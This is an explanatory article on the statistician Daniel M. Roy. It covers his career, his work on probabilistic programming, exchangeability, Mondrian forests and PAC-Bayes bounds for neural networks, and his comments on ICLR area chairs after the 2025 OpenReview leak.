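# Daniel M. Roy on AI risk, AI hype and the theory of machine learning

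## Who is Daniel M. Roy, and what is his research about?

Daniel M. Roy is a statistician and machine learning theorist at the University of Toronto. He studies when a computer can draw sound conclusions from data, and what can be proved mathematically about those conclusions. He is a former Research Director of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Ontario, and has been a visiting researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind since the start of 2026. He also comments on the field on X as @roydanroy.

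Some people describe Roy as sceptical of both AI hype and the argument that AI threatens human survival. Such views would be of interest coming from someone who studies why learning systems succeed or fail and has helped to run a large AI institute. They would also place him in a dispute that divides Canadian AI. Snyder (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a statement ranking AI with nuclear war and pandemics as a possible extinction risk, while executives such as Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere thought that such warnings distract from nearer problems. Snyder does not mention Roy. The label has to be judged by what Roy himself has said, because his employers and theorems cannot show which side he takes.

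### Career

Roy earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. Leslie Kaelbling supervised his doctorate, and he also worked with Josh Tenenbaum's group, which builds computational models of human thought. His 2011 thesis on probabilistic programming won MIT's Sprowls Award. According to the University of Toronto's *Daniel Roy*, the award goes to the year's top theses in computer science. He then held two research fellowships at Cambridge and moved to Toronto in July 2014, based on the dates in The Org's *Daniel Roy*.

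He was a founding faculty member of the Vector Institute. According to CIFAR's *Daniel Roy*, he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post under the national AI strategy, in 2017, and CIFAR renewed the chair in 2023. It is less clear when he became a research director at Vector. An automatically compiled profile, me.sh's *Daniel Roy*, says he was appointed Research Co-Director in October 2023. The Org lists him as Research Director from December 2021, which looks wrong because Graham Taylor had held that post since August 2021, at first as interim director, according to the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022). In an announcement looking ahead to 2026, the Vector Institute quoted Roy as its Research Director. According to a mirrored copy of his personal website, he stepped down on 31 December 2025 to join Google DeepMind in London, and he is on leave from Toronto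 and not taking new students or postdocs.

### Programs that describe probabilities

Roy's early work was largely on probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program contains random steps, such as a coin flip, so its output varies from run to run even on the same input. The program therefore describes a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible output.

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) describes a language of this kind, which Roy helped design and the group first presented in 2008. Its two central operations are "eval", which runs a program and returns one random output, and "query", which does the same but counts only runs in which a stated condition holds.

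In a small example from the paper, a program flips two fair coins. With no further information, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. The condition that at least one coin landed heads rules out two tails and leaves the other three outcomes equally likely, so the chance of two heads rises from 1/4 to 1/3. In Bayesian statistics, the beliefs held before seeing data are the **prior** and the updated beliefs are the **posterior**. Moving from one to the other is called conditioning, and Church does this with `query`. The crudest method runs the program repeatedly and discards every run that breaks the condition. This takes very long when the condition rarely holds, so the paper also offers approximate methods.

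Church lets a researcher describe a model and leave the inference to the language. Previously, researchers mostly had to write the inference code for each new model by hand. In one of the paper's examples, a program describes how rain and a sprinkler each make grass wet, and Church infers whether it rained, given that the grass is wet. There is a trade-off between what a language can express and how efficiently it runs, and *Venture* (2014), a paper on a later language meant to be more practical, places Church at the expressive extreme. Several later languages, including Anglican, WebPPL and Turing, follow in Church's tradition, according to *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022).

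### A limit on automatic inference

Although query works for many programs, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) proved in *On the computability of conditional probability* that no algorithm, however slow, works for all of them. A distribution is computable if a program with access to random coin flips can draw samples from it to any desired accuracy. The theorem shows that even when the joint distribution of two quantities is computable, the distribution of one given the other may not be.

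Their simplest example starts with a hidden coin flip. On heads, the program picks a rational number (a fraction) between 0 and 1 at random from a list. On tails, it picks a point uniformly from the whole interval, which is irrational with probability one. The exact number would therefore reveal the flip, since a rational number means heads and an irrational one means tails. But a computer reads a number digit by digit, and any finite string of digits is the start of both rational and irrational numbers, so no program can ever stop reading and output the result of the flip.

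This might look like a trick, since the right answer jumps between 0 and 1 at every point of the interval. The authors therefore built a second example in which the answer varies continuously almost everywhere. It uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. The construction goes as follows:

1. Pick a program number *n* at random, with probability (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
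2. Generate the binary digits of a number *x* by fair coin flips, while running program *n* alongside, one step per digit.
3. If program *n* halts at some step, draw the digit at that position from a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3. Then go back to fair flips for ever.

Sampling *x* is easy, because generating each digit requires knowing only whether the program has halted yet. Conditioning means going backwards, from *x* to the likely program. Suppose program 0 never halts. Before anyone sees *x*, program 0 is five times as likely as program 1. If program 1 never halts either, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If it does halt, they move to 3.75 to 1 or to 7.5 to 1, depending on whether the digit at the halting position is 0 or 1. Anyone who could compute these odds even roughly would know whether program 1 halts, and the same reasoning applies to every other program. No algorithm can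 decide halting for every program, so none can compute the posterior for this distribution. A further version smooths the construction so that the answer is continuous everywhere, and there is still no algorithm that computes it.

The theorem assumes that one observes a continuous quantity exactly, to infinitely many digits, and it allows any computable distribution, however contrived. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that conditioning is computable in the cases that most statisticians meet. It is computable when the observation takes separate values, each with positive probability; when there is a bounded, computable formula for how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, so that Bayes' rule applies; and when independent, well-behaved noise blurs the measurement, as with a thermometer reading that equals the true temperature plus a random error. Adding noise artificially does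 not avoid the problem, though, because no algorithm can determine in general how small the noise must be for a given accuracy. Even when conditioning is computable, the calculation can take impractically long, including for finite sets of outcomes.

### Data whose order does not matter

Much of statistics assumes that data are **independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.)**, meaning that every example comes from the same unchanging source and no example influences another. Repeated flips of one coin are i.i.d. A weaker assumption is that the data are **exchangeable**, which means that their probability does not depend on their order.

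An urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball illustrates the difference. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The draws are not independent, because drawing a red ball makes red more likely on the next draw. But red then black has the same probability as black then red, 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. According to a classical theorem by Bruno de Finetti, every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden source had first been picked at random and i.i.d. data then drawn from it. For this urn, the hidden source is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

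In *Computable de Finetti measures*, Freer and Roy (2009) proved a computable version of the theorem, which says that an exchangeable sequence of real numbers is computable exactly when the distribution of its hidden source is computable. Their proof also gives a method for converting a program that has to keep track of its past draws, as in the urn example, into one that picks the source once and then makes independent draws, which can run in parallel.

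The same idea extends to networks, where the labelling of the members should not matter. In their survey *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, Orbanz and Roy (2013) explain that a random function on the unit square describes any exchangeable network. Each member gets a random position between 0 and 1, and the function gives the chance of a link between any two positions. They note that de Finetti's result guarantees that a suitable prior exists but does not help in choosing it. This form of exchangeability also excludes sparse networks, in which most pairs have no link. In *The Class of Random Graphs Arising from Exchangeable Random Measures*, Veitch and Roy (2015) proposed a broader class of models that includes sparse networks, and named the object that defines each model a "graphex".

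Roy also worked on the Indian buffet process, a model in which each item may have any number of features. The name comes from an analogy with diners at a buffet, who take several dishes and tend to choose those that earlier diners liked. In *The continuum-of-urns scheme, generalized beta and Indian buffet processes, and hierarchies thereof*, Roy (2015) showed that a continuum of urns, similar to the one above, underlies a general version of the model. He developed further generalisations with Creighton Heaukulani.

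### Cutting space at random

Roy and Yee Whye Teh introduced the Mondrian process in 2009. It divides a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box, with random straight cuts, and the result looks rather like a Piet Mondrian painting. The first cut comes after a random time, which is shorter on average for larger boxes. It crosses one side at a uniformly random point, and the side is chosen with probability proportional to its length. Each of the two pieces is then divided independently in the same way, until a fixed "lifetime" runs out.

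In a rectangle 3 units wide and 1 unit high, cuts arrive at a rate equal to the sum of the side lengths, which is 4, so the average wait for the first cut is 1/4 of a time unit. That cut divides the long side three times out of four. With a lifetime of 1/2, the rectangle has about a 14% chance of staying whole.

*Mondrian Forests* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2014) turned the process into a learning method. A decision tree predicts a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", by splitting the space of possible inputs into boxes and using the labels of the training examples in each box. A random forest averages many such trees. The usual forests need all their training data at once. Earlier online forests, which learn from one example at a time, needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

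Mondrian trees avoid this because of a consistency property. If one grows a tree on a large set of examples and then ignores some of them, the remaining tree has the same distribution as one grown on the smaller set. When a new example arrives, the algorithm can therefore keep the existing tree and draw the missing part at random. It may split a leaf, extend an existing cut, or insert a new cut above older ones. Inserting a cut above older ones becomes more likely the further the new example lies outside the range of the earlier data. The finished forest has the same distribution as one trained on everything at once, whatever the order of the examples.

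In the authors' experiments, Mondrian forests were about as accurate as forests that were periodically retrained from scratch, and more than ten times faster. A drawback is that the cuts ignore the labels, so the forests still cut on a feature that is useless for prediction if its values are spread widely. *Universal consistency and minimax rates for online Mondrian Forests* (2017), later work by other researchers, presents a modified version whose error approaches the lowest achievable as data accumulate, and does so at the best possible rate.

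### Decision rules and infinitesimal priors

A more recent line of Roy's work studies how admissible decision rules relate to Bayes rules, a question that dates from the founding of statistical decision theory. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is Bayes if it has the lowest average loss under some prior. Abraham Wald showed that every admissible rule is Bayes under strong assumptions, but this doesn't hold in general without them.

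Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, restored the equivalence between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing priors to use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Roughly, a rule is admissible exactly when no ordinary rule beats it under some prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal weight. An ordinary prior cannot do this when the states form a continuum, because it has to give nearly all of them zero weight and so can overlook a rule's failure at a single point. The theorem shows that one standard technique for proving admissibility, suitably extended, can in principle always succeed, although it does not specify which prior a statistician should use. In *Daniel Roy*, the Vector Institute credits him with resolving several problems in decision theory that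 had been open for over 70 years.

### Learning from examples

Most of Roy's recent work is in statistical learning theory. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 labelled photographs. Its **training error** is the share of those photographs it gets wrong. Its **test error** is the share it gets wrong among photographs it did not learn from. **Generalisation** means doing well on new examples from the same source, which is what users care about.

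Low training error alone doesn't show that a program will do well on new examples. A program that memorised all 1,000 photographs would have a training error of zero and could do no better than guess on the next one. Error on fresh examples is a more reliable measure, provided the data are i.i.d. If a program's true error rate is 10%, its error on 1,000 fresh photographs will usually fall within about two percentage points of that. The same calculation doesn't work for the training photographs, because the program was adjusted to fit them. Learning theorists look for conditions under which training error is still a reliable guide, and Roy has pursued such guarantees for neural networks, often with Gintare Karolina Dziugaite. In part of this work, "prior" and "posterior" are used more broadly to mean distributions over possible models chosen before and after seeing the data.

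Several of Roy's former doctoral students have continued this research. Jeffrey Negrea, now at the University of Waterloo, worked with Roy on generalisation guarantees and with Blair Bilodeau on prediction when data are not quite i.i.d. Bilodeau later joined the Voleon Group. Mahdi Haghifam uses information theory to study generalisation and memorisation. He shared a best paper award with Roy and others at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and later joined the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Mufan Li, also now at Waterloo, developed mathematical models of very deep and wide neural networks before training. Victor Veitch, Roy's co-author on sparse networks, became a professor of statistics at the University of Chicago.

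## What has he said in public about AI risk, hype and machine learning research?

Roy's known public comments are about peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. He welcomed a change that gave senior reviewers at a large machine learning conference more say over which papers get in, and he also joked that these reviewers are worth no more than paperweights. He has no known public statements on hype, what language models can do, artificial general intelligence, the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) or his "p(doom)", the probability he assigns to AI causing such a catastrophe.

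It is also unconfirmed whether he signed any of the best-known open statements on AI risk: the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the May 2023 statement on extinction, and the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. A signature would be good evidence of concern, but the lack of one would not show that he is unconcerned, because people decline to sign for many reasons and some never see the text.

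The Vector Institute, where Roy worked, did take a position. Hinton, its chief scientific adviser, voiced his fears about AI in the *New York Times* in spring 2023, and the institute responded with a public statement on 3 May (Vector Institute, 2023). The institute said that his cautions did not conflict with its mission, and that ignoring the risks of AI and pausing all AI research would both be unhelpful. The March letter had requested a narrower pause, of six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute also described Hinton's concern as being about misuse, omitting his fear that people could lose control of AI. The statement does not quote Roy, who was on the faculty but not yet research director.

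### What area chairs do

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and acceptance at a leading one can establish a researcher's career. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is among the largest. Authors submit papers through OpenReview, a website that manages the review process and hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Several reviewers each write a report on the paper, score it and rate their confidence. The authors reply, and reviewers can then change their scores. An **area chair**, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and discussion, writes a "meta-review" and recommends a decision.

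Area chairs can do this job in very different ways. Some more or less average the scores and write a paragraph to justify the result. This is quick and protects the chair from accusations of favouritism, but a careless review counts as much as a careful one. Other chairs treat the reviews as advice and reach their own judgement, as an action editor does at a journal. They can discount a bad review, but the decision depends heavily on one person's knowledge and taste.

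The second approach takes a lot of work at a conference this large. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four per submission. Area chairs had extra duties that year because of language models. The organisers ran two detection programs on every review and told chairs which reviews both programs had flagged as entirely machine-written, so that chairs could consider this when judging review quality. Chairs were also the first people to check references that an automated system suspected were invented. That system raised many false alarms, for example over papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

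### The leak of November 2025

On the morning of 27 November 2025, during the discussion between authors and reviewers, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the conference, and the data were circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that a commenter had publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers.

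In *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident*, ICLR described attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and outsiders who harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. It had also received reports that people may have known of the bug since 11 November. So any score that had changed during the discussion was suspect, including the many that reviewers had presumably changed for good reasons.

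The organisers froze the discussion, returned all reviews and scores to their state before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair whose name the attackers did not know. An author who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, although the new chair could still read the exchange that led to it. Starting again with new reviewers would have been simpler, but the organisers judged that it would create an unreasonable amount of work and disrupt other conferences.

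The new chairs had to read the original reviews and the comments and write the meta-review. ICLR extended their deadline to 6 January and put them in groups of three to consult on difficult cases. Chairs who could not cope were able to ask for a smaller load, and emergency chairs would take the rest.

### Roy's defence of the new workload

Many area chairs complained. Roy disagreed in a 5 December post on X that he called a "hot take". The me.sh profile that reproduces the post omits the year, but 2025 fits because ICLR had reassigned its chairs a week earlier. The same profile confuses Roy with a Dan Roy at Texas State University, but a post about ICLR's area chairs is much more likely to come from the machine learning theorist.

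Roy thought the burden was good because the conference's "top researchers" were "finally playing a real role". Each chair was now acting like a journal's action editor, an arrangement he summed up as "Reviewers offer opinions, ACs decide." His argument assumes that chairs had mostly deferred to reviewers until then, that they are better judges than the reviewers, and that they have time to use that judgement.

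ICLR's organisers wrote that the process was "not a major departure" from earlier years, because chairs had always been expected to combine the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion with their own assessment. Roy could accept that these were the rules and still say that few chairs had followed them. His word "finally" suggests that he was thinking of what chairs did in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that, according to the retrospective, the organisers asked the new chairs to infer what the outcome would have been if the discussion had continued normally. The chairs were therefore partly predicting what the reviewers would have concluded, whereas a journal editor judges whether a paper is sound and important. Two reviewers might dislike a paper because they misunderstood its main proof, and the authors' reply might be correct but unlikely to convince them. A chair who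 followed ICLR's instruction literally would reject that paper, even though an editor would accept it.

The editorial comparison is weak in other ways too. An action editor can ask a reviewer a question, seek another opinion or send the paper back for revision. The new chairs inherited a frozen discussion and had about five weeks to decide on each paper. Many must also have received papers further from their own field than an editor would choose to handle.

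The results do not rule out that chairs took on the new editorial role Roy described, but they provide no positive evidence of it. ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of previous years, and took this as a sign that the emergency process had worked. But if chairs had begun to decide for themselves after years of deferring to the scores, one would expect the link between scores and decisions to weaken. Chairs may have thought harder and still reached the same decisions overall, or changed many individual decisions in ways that cancelled out in the total.

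Time is likely to be the greatest obstacle to making the arrangement permanent. If each of the 13,763 papers that received a decision in 2026 took an area chair one extra hour, the total would be about seven years of full-time work. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist writing on Mastodon in October, gave the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 as 60,000, roughly three times as many as in 2026. The conference can recruit three times as many area chairs, but they can't all be top researchers in the sense Roy's argument requires. Hiemstra concluded that it might be better to abandon submissions and invite speakers instead, and called the use of AI for reviewing "completely insane".

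### "Area chairs <= paper weights"

Roy's other known comment on the subject is "Area chairs <= paper weights", where "<=" means "less than or equal to". It seems to be a pun, and could mean either that area chairs are no more useful than paperweights or that they do no better than a formula that weights and combines the reviewers' scores. It isn't clear when Roy wrote it or what prompted it.

In a 2026 essay, Kishan Panaganti treated the joke as a question that data could answer. Panaganti compared reviewers' scores with final decisions in public OpenReview records from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to see how closely a simple formula that gives more weight to confident reviewers could reproduce the decisions. Panaganti wrote the essay with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which fetched the data and wrote the analysis scripts.

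Suppose three reviewers give a paper scores of 8, 6 and 3, with confidence ratings of 2, 4 and 5. The ordinary average is about 5.7. The average weighted by confidence is (8×2 + 6×4 + 3×5) / (2 + 4 + 5) = 55/11 = 5, which is lower because the most confident reviewer gave the lowest score. At ICLR a score of 6 or more leans towards acceptance, so two of the three reviewers favour the paper, but its weighted average is below 6. If the chair rejects it, the decision overrules the majority but is consistent with the weighted average. Any count of how often chairs override reviewers therefore depends partly on how the reviewers' verdict is defined.

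Panaganti measured the link between scores and decisions in several ways. One was the correlation between a paper's score and whether it was accepted. Another was the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, which would be 50% if scores carried no information about decisions and 100% if every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one. Panaganti also checked how many decisions one would predict correctly by assuming that papers above a cutoff score were accepted and the rest rejected.

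Reviewers' scores strongly predicted decisions, especially at ICLR, where reviews of rejected papers are also public. But in what Panaganti calls a "nontrivial set" of exceptions, chairs rejected papers that most reviewers favoured or accepted papers that most reviewers opposed, sometimes going against all the reviewers. Roy's line is therefore false if it means that area chairs never do anything.

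The data are much less helpful for judging whether chairs do anything useful. Scores and decisions can be strongly linked even when chairs are excellent, since a chair who reads a bad paper closely will usually agree with three reviewers who also thought it bad. A chair can also influence the scores by persuading a reviewer during the discussion that an objection is mistaken. If the reviewer then raises the score, the decision will later look as though it simply followed the reviews. A chair who overrides the reviewers may be catching an error they missed or indulging a prejudice, and Panaganti accepts that nobody can determine objectively afterwards which decision was right.

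Some overrides may reflect a shortage of places. If more papers have favourable reviews than a conference is willing to accept, chairs have to reject some that they and the reviewers all like. In May 2026 Sarath Chandar, a machine learning researcher, asked on X what one should conclude when a conference rejects a paper with three favourable reviews while trying to keep its acceptance rate around 25%. Panaganti took up the question and argued that the usual 25% figure is incomplete because it ignores withdrawals, though he did not argue that three favourable reviews should guarantee acceptance.

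ICLR 2026, for example, accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all valid submissions. But authors had withdrawn 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after poor reviews, and the organisers had rejected others for breaking the rules. Among the papers left for area chairs to decide on, the acceptance rate was 38.9%.

### Are the two posts consistent?

They are consistent if the paperweight line is a complaint that area chairs usually rubber-stamp the scores. Roy would then have welcomed the emergency at ICLR because it forced chairs to think. The word "finally" in the December post supports this reading, since it implies that chairs had not been playing a real role before.

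But the line could also mean that area chairs have such poor judgement that a formula would decide at least as well. It would then be odd for him to celebrate giving them more power. He may also have changed his mind, if he wrote the line after December and had seen how the chairs used their new freedom. The passivity reading seems more likely because it fits his only longer statement on the subject, but one joke of unknown date is weak evidence.

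On either reading, the December post doesn't mention that journals normally require editors to explain their decisions to authors. Panaganti considers poor explanation the central problem. Many of the borderline rejections in the audit came with short or poorly organised public explanations, so authors could not tell whether the chair had found a real flaw or had barely read the paper. A brief explanation does not prove that the chair was careless, since much of the work happens in private. Panaganti still recommends that chairs state which evidence decided the matter, especially when they overrule the reviewers, and that conferences assign papers to chairs who know the subject and want to handle them.

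## How can one guarantee that a large neural network will work on new data?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error on a few training examples. Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so one might expect them to memorise the examples and do badly on new data.

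In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how puzzling it is that large networks work on new data. They trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) until training error was about zero, and the networks still did well on new images. They then replaced the labels with random ones, so that there was no pattern linking images to labels, and SGD again brought training error to about zero. The networks could therefore have memorised the real labels too, yet SGD found weights that worked on new images.

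A **generalisation bound** is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, a model's error on new data is no larger than a stated number. The classical way to get one is **uniform convergence**, which means showing that training error is close to error on new data for every model in a class at once, and therefore for whichever model training produces. This cannot work for the class of all networks of a given shape if some of them fit random labels, since those networks have a training error of zero and an error of 50% on new data.

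Theorists often measure the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples, the bound is **vacuous**, meaning it guarantees nothing beyond an error rate of at most 100%. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with only 72 units in its first layer has 784 × 72 = 56,448 weights there, enough to make such bounds vacuous.

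### The PAC-Bayes theorem

**PAC-Bayes** bounds avoid treating all networks alike ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). One chooses a prior P over networks before seeing the data and a posterior Q afterwards, and Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule. David McAllester proved an early version, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger gave it the form below. For m i.i.d. training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

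kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

- ê is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and e is their average error on new examples, which is the unknown.
- kl(ê ‖ e) equals ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)). It is zero when the two error rates are equal and grows as they move apart, so a limit on it gives a limit on e.
- KL(Q ‖ P) is the **KL divergence**, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. If P is spread evenly over 1,000 networks and Q settles on one of them, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If Q is spread evenly over 500 of them, it is only ln 2, or about 0.7.
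- δ is the chance that an unrepresentative training set makes the guarantee fail. Making δ smaller costs little, because it enters through a logarithm.

The theorem covers a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. The KL divergence would be infinite if Q were concentrated on one trained network, though that would be more natural, because a prior spread over continuous weights gives any single setting zero probability. Spreading Q over a region makes the divergence finite. The bound is good if the trained weights lie in a wide region where nearly all networks fit the data and this region is not too far from the prior.

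### The first useful numbers for large networks

Langford and Rich Caruana had computed such a bound in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move before training error rose. In a large network this reveals little, because changing one weight alone usually has almost no effect. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, adjusted all the weights together and minimised the bound itself:

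1. Choose random starting weights and centre a Gaussian prior on them. The theorem allows this because the starting weights do not depend on the images.
2. Train the network with SGD, here to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. This gives a first posterior.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights and variances so that the training loss under noise plus a penalty from the theorem is as small as possible. More noise generally lowers the KL divergence but raises the training error.
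5. Estimate the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights, and solve the inequality for e.

One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters. After step 4 its training error under noise was 2.8% and the KL divergence was 5,144. The logarithmic terms add about 27, including a small charge for tuning the prior's variance during the optimisation. The right-hand side is therefore (5,144 + 27) / 54,999, or about 0.094. An error rate of 16.1% gives the same value on the left:

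0.028 ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094

Any higher error rate would violate the inequality, so 16.1% is the bound. It holds with probability 96.5%, which also accounts for the sampling in step 5.

| | 600 units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
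| Test error with noise | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

The bound for the 600-unit network is nearly five times its measured test error of 3.4%. It is still far more informative than the VC dimension, whose best known upper limit was 26 million, more than 400 times the number of training images. Making the network five times larger raised the bound only to 22.3%. The bound was vacuous for a network trained on random labels, as it had to be, because such a network does no better than guessing on new data.

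The theorem bounds the noisy network's average error on new images from the same source as the training images. It doesn't cover any particular image, or digits from a different source. It also doesn't strictly cover the network that SGD produced, which has no noise and a test error of 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy found that SGD's weights lay well inside the region they had mapped, which suggests that SGD had found a wide region of good networks. They did not prove that SGD always finds such a region, or why it does.

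### Better priors, and the case for a test set

Most of the gap between 2.8% and 16.1% comes from the KL divergence. The divergence is small only if the prior is close to where training ends up, which is hard to arrange without looking at any data. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), by Roy and co-authors, showed that tight bounds sometimes require a prior that depends on the data. But the standard theorem does not allow a prior chosen with the same examples used to compute the bound.

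Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, relaxed this rule. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one training example alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A prior chosen this way depends so little on each example that the theorem still holds with an extra term on the right-hand side. According to *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017), this term is typically about 2ε². For ε = 0.1 it is 0.02, or about two percentage points of error when training error is zero. For ε = 1 it is 2, and the bound can't be lower than 86%. So the privacy has to be strong, which limits how much the prior can depend on the data.

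A simpler method is to train the prior on some of the examples and compute the bound on the others, as in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021). The posterior can still use all the examples. Suppose training the prior on half of the 55,000 MNIST images cut the KL divergence from 5,144 to 100. With an error of 2.8% on the other half, the bound would be about 4.5%, even though it is computed on only half the images.

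Anyone with enough spare examples can certify a particular network without PAC-Bayes, by testing it on examples held out from training. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, the guaranteed error is only about half a percentage point above the measured error. For the original 600-unit network, the guaranteed error is roughly 2.3%, without any noise or optimisation of bounds. PAC-Bayes can have an advantage when examples are scarce, because all of them can still be used for training.

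But Dziugaite and Roy mainly wanted to explain why a network works on new data. A test shows that it does, while their bound also identifies a property of the trained weights that is enough to guarantee it. A prior trained on data weakens this explanation, because it leaves open why the prior was so good.

### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

After 2017, theorists proposed many other bounds, mostly based on uniform convergence over a smaller class of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) showed that some of these bounds got worse with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network one example at a time on MNIST training sets of different sizes. Doubling the training set cut test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%.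 The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

They then proved that in some cases no choice of class would help. In their simplest example, each input has a short part that carries the signal and a very long part that is pure noise. The classifier gives each input a score, which is positive if the answer is correct. The signal always contributes 4. Training also adds the noise of every training example to the weights, so a training example's own noise contributes about 32, for a total of 36. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the weights and contributes almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the classifier is right on nearly all new examples.

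Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the scores to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole dataset wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, this bad dataset was just as likely to occur as the real one. Uniform convergence allows one to ignore a small fraction of possible datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The best uniform bound is therefore close to 100%, even if the class contains only classifiers that training would produce, all with tiny true errors.

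Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a network trained in the usual way to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its test error was small. They conjectured that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data.

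Nagarajan and Kolter's proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions. On a bad dataset the classifier looks far worse than it is, whereas users worry about one that looks better than it is. The argument might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to get one from existing tools, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. They did not rule out success with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and Nagarajan repeated this caveat in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Their result also does not contradict the 2017 bounds, which apply to networks with added noise that may smooth out the irregularities.

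The reply came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They agreed that uniform convergence fails for the learned classifier in such cases, and applied it to a **surrogate**, a similar classifier that depends less on the details of the training data. On average, the gap between the original's true error and its training error is the sum of three differences:

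- the original's true error minus the surrogate's true error
- the surrogate's true error minus its training error
- the surrogate's training error minus the original's training error

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle line, and other arguments can deal with the rest.

In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of them are ones. The classifier is wrong only when an input is not in the training set but flipping all its bits gives a training example. With 1,000 training examples of 40 bits, its true error is less than one in a billion. But it gets almost every example wrong on the flipped training set, so uniform convergence fails as before.

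The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of each training example and redraws them at random for every prediction. Its average true error is the same as the original classifier's, and its error on the flipped training set falls from about 100% to about one in a million. Uniform convergence works for the surrogate, and their theorem limits the original classifier's generalisation gap to about 0.7%.

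The other example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the surrogate is the same method trained on labels without noise. Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error in the original theorem. The corrected version needs the same conditions as an earlier result by Peter Bartlett and colleagues and gives a similar bound, so it is more a new interpretation of that result than a new guarantee.

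The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be part of the explanation in cases where it fails when applied directly. It does not overturn Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, and they had suggested that uniform convergence might work for the simple part of a network. Negrea and colleagues designed each surrogate with full knowledge of how the data arose, and did not provide one for a deep network trained on real images, where an explanation is most needed. Surrogates remain in use, for example in *Bound to Disagree* (2026).

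### Small teachers and scaling laws

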